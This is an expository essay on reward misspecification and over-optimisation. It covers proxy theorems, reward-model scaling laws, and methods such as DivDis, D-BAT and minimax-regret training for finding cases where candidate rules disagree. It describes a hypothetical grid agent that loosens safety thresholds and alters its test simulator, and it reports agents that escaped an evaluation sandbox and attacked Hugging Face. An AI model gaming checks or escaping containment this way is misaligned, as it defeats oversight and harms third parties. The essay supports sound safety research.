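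### One error, two outcomes

The loss is easy to calculate in a small example. A system has 100 units of resources. A happy person takes 1 unit to create and is worth 1. A figure that mimics one takes 0.001 units and is worth nothing, but the learner values it at 0.01. The learner values people correctly and overvalues each figure by only a hundredth of a person's value.

Suppose first that value is linear, so that twice as many people are worth twice as much. With p people and f figures, the learned score is p + 0.01f and the true value is p. A unit of budget adds 1 to the score if spent on a person and 10 if spent on figures, so the system spends the whole budget on 100,000 figures. The score is then 1,000 and the true value is zero, whereas spending the whole budget on people would have given the best possible true value, 100.

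Now suppose that value grows with the square root of each number, so that each additional person or figure adds less than the one before. The learned score is √p + 0.01√f, and the true value is √p. If the system spends x on people, it can buy 1,000(100 − x) figures, and its score is

√x + 0.316·√(100 − x).

This is highest when the system spends ten times as much on people as on figures, which makes x about 91. The system still buys about 9,100 useless figures, but the true value is 9.53 out of a possible 10, a loss of 4.7%.

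The table varies the figure's cost and the form of the learned score. The credit for a figure is 0.01 throughout.

| Learned score | Cost of a figure | Budget spent on people | Share of possible value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| p + 0.01f | 0.02 | 100 | 0% |
| p + 0.01f | 0.001 | 0 | 100% |
| √p + 0.01√f | 0.001 | 91 | 4.7% |
| √p + 0.01√f | 0.0001 | 50 | 29% |
| √p + 0.01√f | 0.00001 | 9 | 70% |
| √(p + 0.01f) | 0.001 | 0 | 100% |

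In the linear case, the loss is either zero or total. At a cost of 0.001 per figure, a credit of 0.0009 does no harm, but a credit of 0.0011 causes a total loss. The system compares credit per unit of cost, so a tiny error matters if it concerns something with an even smaller cost.

Separate square roots make the loss gradual, because each additional person the learner does without lowers its own score by more than the last. This protection weakens as figures become easier to make, so a system that invents better manufacturing can do more damage with the same training and the same learned values.

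In the last row, the learner counts a figure as a hundredth of a happy person and takes the square root of the combined total. The purchase that gives the largest total also gives the largest square root, so the system again buys only figures. Diminishing returns protect people here only if the learner counts people and figures separately. A learner that follows rule S counts them together, because it values both for the same outward signs.

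### Whether value is fragile

Soares assumes, without argument, Yudkowsky's thesis that human values are complex and fragile. No simple principle generates all of them, and getting a single dimension wrong, for instance by giving freedom too little weight, could destroy almost everything worth having.

Values could be complex without being fragile. Whether losing one dimension of value ruins everything depends on how the dimensions combine. Suppose there are ten, each scored from 0 to 1. If total value is their average, a world that scores 0 on one and 1 on the rest has 90% of the maximum value. If total value is their product, the same world is worth nothing, and a world that scores 0.9 on every dimension has about 35% of the maximum.

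Neither a product nor a sum seems right for everything people care about. Having a mind works like a factor in a product, because a smile has no value as happiness if nobody is happy. Variety in music seems more like a term in a sum, because a world with less of it would be worse but still worth living in. The thesis is most convincing for dimensions that work like factors, including the one that separates people from figures.

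Fragility also depends on how strongly a system optimizes. A world that happens to be short of freedom may keep most of its value, but a system that gains from reducing freedom will keep reducing it, perhaps to a level that no ordinary accident would produce.

### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021; first presented in 2020) work out when such pushing must end badly in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a robot changes a world with L attributes, and people prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase forever. The robot's objective, or proxy, includes only some of them. The robot raises its score step by step and eventually gets as close to the maximum as the resources allow.

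One example is a system that recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. The limit on resources is that the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designers find revenue and engagement easiest to measure, so they include only those two in the proxy.

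Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, and diversity and well-being both start at 7, for a utility of 16. The system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement. At first this helps, because a small cut in diversity frees enough resources for a large increase in revenue. Utility peaks at 20, when all four reach 5. But the proxy keeps rising, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are both 7.07 and the other two are zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

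Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could still raise its score by reducing that attribute and using the freed resources to increase something in the proxy.

This alone need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value might be tolerable. In the example, pushing well-being below zero would free no resources, so the loss stops there. Their main theorem identifies the conditions for an unlimited loss. Its assumptions are:

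- Utility is continuous and increases with every attribute, and so does the use of resources.
- The proxy is fixed, omits at least one attribute, and increases continuously with every attribute it mentions.
- For every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.
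- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, complete optimisation brings utility to u or below, no matter how low u is. How far the omitted attribute must be able to fall depends on u.

To see why, let u be a terrible level of utility. The set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. Taking resources from an omitted attribute in that state and using them to raise an attribute in the proxy produces a state with a higher proxy score, which is feasible if the omitted attribute can go that low. The highest-scoring feasible states therefore all have utility below u, and the robot ends up among them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the set is not compact for some u, they can construct an incomplete proxy and a path along which the proxy reaches its limit while utility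 keeps returning to at least u.

This theorem doesn't cover the budget example, because the learner there omits nothing that people value but adds something worthless, and because the number of people can't fall below zero. The loss still comes from competition for resources, but it can't exceed what there was to gain.

### Diminishing returns can make an omission worse

People who doubt that small errors are dangerous often point out that most good things have diminishing returns. If the ten-thousandth figure adds little even to the learner's mistaken score, the learner has reason to spend resources on other things. The square-root version of the budget example supports this argument, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results complicate it.

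The sensitivity of an attribute is the extra utility from a small increase divided by the extra resources it uses. The compactness condition holds if sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows. This result also assumes that utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that the resources needed for a small increase never become negligible. Diminishing returns can therefore help guarantee the loss. The gains from increasing an attribute in the proxy shrink as it grows, and each further cut in an omitted attribute reduces utility by at least as much as the one before.

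The two findings are consistent. In the budget example, the learner counts people correctly, so its score reflects the growing loss from giving them up. When an objective omits an attribute, the loss to people grows in the same way, but the score doesn't reflect it.

Suppose people value two goods that each cost 1 per unit, and the budget is again 100. If total value is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, the best plan buys 50 of each, for a value of 14.1. A learner that omits one good buys 100 of the other, for a value of 10, which is 29% lower. If total value is instead the sum of the logarithms, it falls without limit as the amount of the omitted good approaches zero. Both formulas have diminishing returns, but they differ in how bad it is to have none of one good. The logarithmic formula also ranks outcomes in the same order as the product of the two amounts, the case where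 value is fragile.

A developer who hopes diminishing returns will limit the damage therefore has to check whether the learned objective gives the good any weight, and how bad it would be to have none of it.

### Objectives that mention everything imperfectly

A learned reward model rarely omits an attribute entirely, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy does. It may respond to everything in its input and still contain too little information about what people want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies this case for an agent that understands its environment and maximises a fixed score for outcomes.

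Their example is an agent that maintains software for an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent that acted at random would be very unlikely to do either, so the danger comes from the agent's competence, as it does with the system that can build 100,000 figures.

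Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on the information about people's values that an objective must contain to be safe:

information ≥ D / a

Here a is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that grows as good outcomes become rarer among those an agent would reach by maximising an arbitrary objective. Dividing by a makes the bound much larger, because any single good outcome may turn out to be unachievable, so the objective has to cover enough alternatives for the agent to achieve at least one.

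Suppose the threshold for safety is 0.5, maximising an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, and a is one in a million. Then D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A ranked pair provides at most one bit, so people would have to rank more than two million pairs if rankings were the only source of information. But 2.3 million bits would fit in a file of less than 300 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of the text a language model trains on.

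Marklund and colleagues reach far larger figures, in the millions of terabytes, by assuming that specifying a single outcome takes terabytes. But D depends on the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be much less than the information needed to describe one outcome in full. The bound is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

The first theorem also assumes that the true value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups and assuming that a learner generalises perfectly within each group and not at all between groups. Real learners generalise in more complicated ways, and pretraining gives a language model many connections between cases. The results specify what a learner without those connections would need, but they can't show that a language model lacks them.

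### Why low training error isn't enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on cases like those in its training data. The title of a 2025 conference paper by Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues states the problem with this: *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*. Regret is the value lost by choosing something other than the best option. Fluri and colleagues use a normalised version, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, explain:

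regret = (best value − value achieved) / (best value − worst value)

A regret of 0 means the best possible result and 1 the worst.

The linear budget example shows how low error and high regret can occur together. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 labelled outcomes. The learner scores 999 of them perfectly and overrates the single figure in the other by 0.01, so its average error is only 0.00001. The optimised system then produces an outcome with 100,000 figures and no people. The learner's score for that outcome is wrong by 1,000, and the regret is 1.

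The final error differs from the average error for two reasons. Figures appear in one training outcome in a thousand, but after optimisation they appear in everything the system makes. The system also makes them in quantities that no label covered. The robots in Tien and colleagues' experiments moved into unfamiliar cases in a similar way, and failed even though their reward models were over 90% accurate.

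The worry largely disappears if the errors are small everywhere, including in unfamiliar cases. Suppose the learned score of every achievable outcome is within ε of its true value. The outcome the system chooses has a learned score at least as high as the best outcome's. The chosen outcome's true value can be at most ε below its learned score, and the best outcome's true value can be at most ε above its learned score. So the choice is at most 2ε worse than the best. With an ε of 0.5 in the budget example, the system would choose an outcome with a true value of at least 99.

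It is hard to know whether ε is small. The guarantee concerns whole outcomes, and the learner's error is 1,000 for the outcome as a whole, though only 0.01 per figure. A developer would have to bound the largest error over every outcome the system could bring about, which a test on held-out data can't do. If errors can add up across copies, the number of possible copies matters as much as the error on each.

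A system tends to overrate the options it chooses, even if its errors average out to zero across all options. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg point out in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) that optimisation systematically favours answers that a preference model overvalues, and so amplifies its errors. For example, suppose 1,000 options are all worth zero, and their learned scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The option with the highest score will be overrated by about 3.2 on average.

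High regret isn't always a disaster, either. In their paper on catastrophic performance, Marklund and colleagues propose comparing a system with two other reference points. One is the baseline, the value people would have if nobody deployed the system. The other, which they call orthogonal value, is the value of a simply described world with no connection to what people want. In the game Minecraft, that might be a landscape of randomly placed blocks, with neither the city a player had spent years building nor a city designed to horrify the player. They measure how catastrophic a result is by how far it falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value.

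Suppose that 60 of the 100 units in the budget already support happy people and the other 40 are unused. With linear value, the baseline is 60. The system takes over the whole budget and reduces the value to zero. With separate square roots, the baseline is 7.75 and the system achieves 9.53, so people are better off with the system than without it, despite its mistaken belief about figures.

### Measuring over-optimised reward models

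*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study measuring how the true value changes as a system optimises a learned score harder. Using human labellers to measure this would have been too expensive, so the researchers at OpenAI treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels.

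They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest learned score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the learned score kept rising.

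Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence K between the original and optimised models, in units called nats. With d = √K, these formulas fit the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the reward model and its data. Under the best-of-n formula, R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, which is twice as far. Since K is the square of d, a system that goes to four times the best divergence loses all its gains. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

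Larger reward models and more data raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers did not make over-optimisation worse. The larger model's gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, though it improved less because its answers were better to begin with.

Simple noise can't explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Optimisation then selects partly for noise, so the true score rises more slowly than the learned one, but it never falls on average. If the true score and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of learned score brings an average of half a point of true score. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as one that becomes larger or more systematic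 among the highest-scoring answers.

Later work found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on ranked pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements of the answers used in place of the true score. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A system can still exploit other proxies after one known proxy is removed.

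Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true scores of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the average gain in true score satisfies

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

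where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in this model the labels carry no information about any others. The system can't do better than to find the best suitable answer among those, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number.

If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37%. Doubling the ceiling would take about a trillion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. For best-of-n sampling, this means trying about ten times as many answers when there are ten times as many comparisons.

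Experiments tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, trained on noise-free labels, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in M accounted for 57.1%. Log M accounted for 99.0%, so the exact curve is uncertain for that model. Under either logarithmic formula, returns on additional labels of the same kind diminish quickly.

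These experiments show that over-optimisation is regular enough to predict within a given set-up. They don't establish how much human value a deployed system would lose, because each used another model's scores as the "truth". If that gold model failed to detect the same distinctions as the smaller models, its scores wouldn't reflect any loss involving those distinctions.

### What limits on search can do

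No real system searches every possible outcome, and most developers stop training long before the learned score reaches its maximum. This is a serious objection to arguments that assume complete optimisation, and the theorems themselves support it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy can help near the starting point if it contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the robot doesn't waste resources. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement begin with seven times the sensitivity of diversity and well-being. Utility rises to a peak of 20, where all four sensitivities are equal. A developer who stopped there would keep the gain, but continuing to optimize the same proxy eventually leads to a loss. The danger would disappear if the robot could hold every unmentioned attribute constant, but the robot would first have to know what those attributes are.

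In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove a related result that they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a little information about people's values can support an objective that improves on doing nothing useful, provided the agent optimises it gently enough. The theorem shows that a suitable amount of optimisation exists, but doesn't specify how much.

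The protection a limit gives also depends on the kind of search. Suppose a model proposes the plan to build figures once in a million attempts, and the learned score ranks it above all others. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 will choose the plan only about 0.1% of the time, but with n = 10 million it is almost certain to. The small search is safe because the plan rarely appears among its samples, even though the learned values are just as wrong.

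Best-of-1,000 sampling moves the model by about 5.9 nats of divergence. Reinforcement learning could, in principle, use all 5.9 nats to make the figure plan more likely, and the model would then produce it about 48% of the time. Gao and colleagues warn that well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially with little divergence, and that developers shouldn't use divergence to compare optimisation methods. In their experiments, penalising divergence during reinforcement learning had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at the same divergence, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

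A limit must also hold when breaking it would raise the score. Formenti and colleagues cite an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating agents it intended to keep in isolated environments. The agents exploited weaknesses in the evaluation system to reach the public internet, then escalated to a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in pursuit of the evaluation's score. The score didn't come from a reward model trained on people's labels, so the incident is not evidence about learned values, but it does show that a developer can't assume a system's search will stay within the intended limits.

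## Finding the cases on which candidate rules disagree

A wrong rule causes harm on separating cases, where candidate rules disagree, so a developer needs to find some of them before an optimising system does. Ordinary tests are a poor way to find them because they sample common cases, among which separating cases are usually rare or absent.

### Why high test scores can hide a wrong rule

Suppose a reward model follows rule S, people care about rule M, and the two rules disagree on one test case in 1,000. The model gets that case wrong and all the others right, so it scores 99.9%. A second model that follows rule M but makes random errors on 0.2% of cases scores 99.8%. A developer who chooses the model with the higher score will choose the one that follows the wrong rule.

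A random test may contain no cases on which the rules disagree, and a model with the wrong rule then gets a perfect score. If the rules disagree on one case in 1,000, the chance that 1,000 random cases include none of these is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The developer would need about 3,000 random cases for a 95% chance of including at least one.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) consider the set of all rules whose average error on the training distribution is at most some small number ε. Two rules that each err on at most 0.1% of cases can disagree on at most 0.2% of them, so testing on more cases of the same kind gives little reason to prefer either. They may still disagree on every case of a different kind. Lee and colleagues mention a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier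 can do well on these images by detecting the drain, and then do worse on untreated patients.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) raised this as a general concern about machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They argued that models with equal scores on ordinary tests can behave differently under stress tests, which probe a particular change in conditions. Later researchers have accepted that this ambiguity exists and tried to address it. Lee and colleagues, for example, credit the paper with identifying the problem but say it offers no general solution, and they propose a method of their own.

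### Noticing that two ideas fit

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at MIRI had already described what a solution would need to do in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), where they call the problem inductive ambiguity identification. They want a system to recognise when its training data doesn't determine how to classify a new case, and to consult a person only then. Without that limit, a system could trivially avoid mistakes by asking about everything.

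They illustrate the problem with the tank parable and a story they heard from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. His laboratory had trained a classifier to distinguish types of bugs on microscope slides, and it was remarkably accurate. But the slides for each type were made on different days, the air bubbles varied in size from day to day, and the classifier had learned to go by the bubbles.

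Such a system can fail to learn the intended distinction if its user labels only the cases that are hardest for it to classify. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article on a website about AI alignment, describes a tank classifier that has learned to detect brightness instead. Pictures of medium brightness are the hardest for it to classify, so it shows its user random patterns of medium-bright pixels. The user, who doesn't know why these images were chosen, answers that none of them contains a tank. The classifier then learns to count only very bright pictures as tanks. The answers refine its brightness threshold without revealing that the user had a different idea in mind.

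A learner that follows rule S would make the same mistake by requesting labels for half-smiles. After enough answers, it could determine exactly how broad a smile has to be, but it would still not have requested a label for a lifelike figure with a perfect smile. A person looking at the original labels might notice that "happy people" and "things that look happy" both fit them, and ask which was meant.

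Arbital suggests several ways to get a machine to do something similar. One is to block the concept the system has already learned, retrain it on the same labels, and see whether it learns a substantially different one. Another is to generate random examples of the learned concept and check whether a second program can distinguish them from the real positive examples. If a learner that follows rule S generated smiling figures, the second program might distinguish the real examples by their living bodies. It might also use the fact that they all wore clothes from the same decade, so someone would still have to judge which differences matter.

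A commenter on the article doubted that this was a problem of induction, arguing that a moderately sophisticated system could predict what people would say about two proposed ways of classifying a new case, and that the hard part would be getting it to care. The reply was that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a user wants, can't assume it already knows this each time it makes a basic inference. The commenter agreed, and added that easier inferences could guide harder ones if the designers thought carefully about how much to trust the earliest. Language models can predict what people would say better than any system available at the time of the exchange, but developers also have to test those predictions.

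### Why the standard ways of expressing doubt fall short

Statisticians and computer scientists have many methods for measuring uncertainty. Taylor and colleagues reviewed the main ones and concluded that none solves this problem.

Bayesian methods keep a probability for each possible rule. If a tank classifier has a variable for how much brightness matters, and the data doesn't determine its value, the classifier will automatically be uncertain about a tank in dim light. The difficulty is including the right variables. Adding a third weight to the earlier two-weight example more than doubled the estimated chance that minds had a negative weight.

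In active learning, a system keeps every rule that fits the labels well enough and asks people to label cases that will eliminate some of those rules. This is close to what is needed, and it works well when the possible rules are simple. For richer families of rules, the usual guarantees assume that the system's later cases will be drawn independently from a distribution it could sample during training. Taylor and colleagues point out that a system's own behaviour can break this assumption. An army that learns about a tank detector may disguise its tanks, just as spammers reword messages to get past a filter. A system that can build figures breaks the assumption more directly, by creating cases of a kind the training distribution never contained.

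Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels for each case instead of a single label. With a target of 95%, the set contains the correct label about 95% of the time, provided that the order of the cases carries no information. But the guarantee is an average over all cases. If separating cases make up 0.1% of the total, a predictor can be confidently wrong about every one of them and use only a fiftieth of its 5% error allowance. Taylor and colleagues also object that a 5% error rate is too high where a single mistake could be disastrous.

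They are more hopeful about a framework called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner keeps a list of plausible rules and gives a verdict only when all of them agree. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, and a person supplies the label. Suppose the list contains S, M and S × M. A mimicking figure is good under S and bad under the other two, so the learner outputs ⊥. If the person labels the case "bad", the learner deletes S. M and S × M still disagree about a happy person who shows no sign of happiness, so the learner outputs ⊥ again, and the second label leaves only one rule. With accurate labels, a learner that starts with k definite rules needs at most k − 1 of them, because each label deletes at least one rule.

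Requesting labels only when candidate rules disagree works only if the correct rule is on the list. A learner whose list contains "smiles" and "smiles and speaks" will rate a smiling, speaking figure good under both rules, so it won't request a label even if the correct rule would rate the figure bad. Researchers also know efficient KWIK ("knows what it knows") algorithms only for simple families of rules, such as short lists and weighted sums of a few features. If an algorithm must tolerate the correct rule being missing, the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features. To use this method with a neural network, a developer first needs a practical way to produce a short list of rules that differ in useful ways.

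### Training several rules at once

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, produces such a list. A neural network processes each case, and two or more small output layers, called heads, each turn the result into a separate verdict. The developer supplies the labelled cases and a pool of unlabelled ones from the setting where the system will work. Training then minimises the sum

errors on labelled cases + λ₁ · (mutual information between heads) + λ₂ · (imbalance).

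The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. The errors term makes every head fit the labels. Mutual information measures how well one head's verdicts on the unlabelled pool predict another's, and is zero when the two sets of verdicts are statistically independent. The imbalance term keeps each head's share of positive verdicts near an expected level, so that a head can't become independent by classifying everything in the pool as good.

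Lee and colleagues ask for independence instead of disagreement because one head could disagree with another on every unlabelled case just by reversing its verdicts. The two heads would then use the same features, and the developer would learn nothing about alternatives.

Suppose the pool contains equal numbers of the four outcomes in the original example: visibly happy people, visibly suffering people, figures that mimic happiness, and happy people who show nothing. Rule S rates the visibly happy people and the figures good. Rule M rates both kinds of happy people good. M rates half the cases good whether S rates them good or bad, so the mutual information between S and M is zero. Between S and S × M it is about 0.31 bits. A network with two heads is therefore pushed towards S and M, and it may never represent S × M.

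After training, a developer using DivDis ranks the unlabelled cases by how much the heads disagree on them, has people label the few with the largest gaps, and keeps the head that gets most of them right. In the example, these cases would be the figures and the happy people who show nothing. If people rate the figures bad and the others good, the developer keeps M. If people rate both groups bad, as S × M implies, each head is right about half the cases. A tie like this is a sign that neither head has the right rule.

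Lee and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. They removed every exception from the labelled data, so that all waterbirds appeared over water and all landbirds over land. The unlabelled data still contained mismatched pictures. They then measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background that it classified least accurately.

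| Method, with two heads or models | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Two models trained separately | 34.8% |
| Two models trained separately, then choosing one with extra labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Once the heads differ, picking the better one takes few labels. In these fully correlated tests, DivDis with four labels from the new setting did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128. In another test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck, and in training the digit always indicated which vehicle was shown. One label was enough to pick the better head. That head was over 75% accurate on new pictures that paired digits and vehicles at random, while the other methods did no better than chance.

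Sometimes even that label is unnecessary. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced each head showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. A developer who knows that the vehicle matters can choose the right head by looking at the heat maps for a single training image.

DivDis does not always outperform other methods. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, its accuracy on the group it classified worst was 55.0%, with or without group labels for tuning. A rival method, JTT, reached 81.1% with those labels but only 40.6% without them. DivDis is therefore most useful to a developer who doesn't yet know which distinction is missing.

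### Training a second rule against the first

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. They train one model on the labels, then train a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled cases. This is close to Arbital's suggestion of blocking the learned concept and trying again.

If the existing model gives an unlabelled case a probability p₁ of being good, and the new model gives it p₂, the penalty for agreement is

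−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two models' verdicts differ, if each is drawn independently. Suppose the existing model gives a mimicking figure a 0.9 probability of being good. The penalty is 1.71 if the new model also gives it 0.9, but falls to 0.20 if the new model gives it 0.1. Training adds these penalties to the errors on the labelled cases, which pushes the new model to fit the labels in a different way.

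Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case with the same structure as S and M. Two yes-or-no features always match each other and the label in the training data, and the existing model uses only one of them. If the unlabelled data contains both mismatched combinations, the new model that minimises the total penalty uses only the other feature. It has to reverse the existing model's classification of every mismatched case, so it classifies figures as bad and happy people who show nothing as good, as rule M does.

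The proof works only if the pool contains both figures and happy people who hide their feelings. Without those people, the new model would learn to rate figures as bad, and rules M and S × M would fit its ratings equally well.

In one experiment, each digit had its own colour in training and a random colour in testing. An ordinary model recognised 12.3% of the recoloured digits, and the D-BAT model recognised 90.2%. Pagliardini and colleagues also varied the source of the unlabelled pictures to find out how closely these pictures have to resemble the cases the system will be used on.

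| Task | Ordinary model | D-BAT, pool like the test cases | D-BAT, pool of a different kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits joined to clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digits joined to cars and trucks | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on the first two tasks. For cars and trucks, most of the benefit disappeared with the pool of a different kind, which contained frogs, cats and other subjects but no cars or trucks. The results are for whichever of D-BAT's two models had the higher validation accuracy, so a developer still needs some cases that show which model is better.

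### What the unlabelled cases have to contain

Neither method can discover a distinction that is missing from both the labels and the unlabelled pool. Suppose everyone in the pool is either happy or suffering, and shows it. Every head that fits the labels classifies these cases the same way, so the pressure to differ can't separate S from M and can only make the heads fit the labels less well. The two methods therefore replace the need for labelled figures with a need for unlabelled ones. That need is often much easier to meet, because a developer can collect many unlabelled cases without knowing which of them matter, but someone or something still has to produce the figures.

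An unsuitable pool can also create a new shortcut. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when it is easier to recognise the unlabelled data than to learn a different feature. If all the labelled cases were photographs and all the unlabelled ones were computer drawings, a model could follow rule S on photographs and reverse it on drawings. It would fit the labels and disagree as required, but only by telling drawings from photographs. A developer can reduce this risk by taking the pool from several sources and including cases that resemble the labelled ones.

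### Why models trained alike fail together

A common way to measure uncertainty is to train an ensemble of models from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as a warning. This detects errors that vary between training runs, but misses errors that every model makes because of a shared inductive bias.

On Waterbirds, using additional labels to choose between two separately trained models raised accuracy only from 34.8% to 36.0%, because neither model had learned to classify images by the bird.

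Pagliardini and colleagues measured how confident such ensembles are on unfamiliar pictures. They trained four-member ensembles on five classes of photographs and then tested them on pictures from a different collection. The ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen class a probability above 0.9, although none of the classes was right. The D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 0.7. Accuracy on familiar pictures was almost the same, at 92% and 91.2%.

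Adding members to the ensemble helps little when one of the rules is rare. If each training run has a 1% chance of producing rule M and otherwise produces rule S, ten runs will all produce rule S about 90% of the time. The ten models will then agree that a mimicking figure is good, and a developer who relies on disagreement will miss the problem. Language models from different families may also share biases, since the four models in Liu and colleagues' study arranged values in much the same way.

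This evidence comes from image classifiers, and neither paper tested ensembles of reward models. But the mechanism doesn't depend on images, so if reward models share the same pretraining and rankings, their agreement should reassure a developer only about errors that come from chance.

### Letting an adversary choose the training cases

DivDis and D-BAT find separating cases in a pool that someone has collected. When an agent learns in simulation, a program can search the simulation for them instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training in which an adversary repeatedly chooses the game levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible performance.

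They write V(π, θ) for the average return that a policy π earns in level θ under the true goal. A policy is a complete plan for how to act in every situation. Its regret in a level is

G(π, θ) = (best possible return in θ) − V(π, θ).

Ordinary training maximizes a policy's average return over a fixed mixture of levels, whereas minimax-regret training minimizes its worst-case regret across possible mixtures.

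Suppose a share α of the training levels separates the true goal from a proxy, and in each of these levels some policy that is perfect for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return under the true goal. After release, the share of such levels rises to β. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose return is within ε of the best. By the first theorem, if α ≤ ε, ordinary training can produce a policy that is perfect for the proxy but falls more than βC short of the best possible return after release.

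The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy. This policy loses nothing in levels where the goals agree, and at most 1 in each level where they differ. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α, which is too small for training to rule the policy out. With α and ε both at 0.01, C at 0.5 and β at 1, a policy that scores within 1% of perfect in training can lose more than half the possible return afterwards.

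The second theorem says that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret satisfies

V(π, Λ) ≥ (best possible return on Λ) − ε

for every mixture Λ of the same levels. A policy that acts perfectly in each level has zero regret everywhere, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every mixture, including the one it meets after release. This version assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its level, and the guarantee weakens when it can't.

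An adversary that minimised return instead of maximising regret would keep choosing mazes where the cheese is walled off, because every policy earns zero there. The agent would learn nothing from these mazes. Their regret is also zero, so an adversary that maximises regret avoids them.

### How the mazes turned out

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated mouse in small mazes. In one task, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and in another, it is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse has to collect keys to open chests, and there are usually more chests than keys. The researchers varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the mouse on separating levels.

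They compared ordinary training with training against two kinds of adversary. The simpler one stores 4,096 levels that have produced high regret and returns to them repeatedly. The more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall or the mouse's starting position, and keeps the edited levels if their regret is high.

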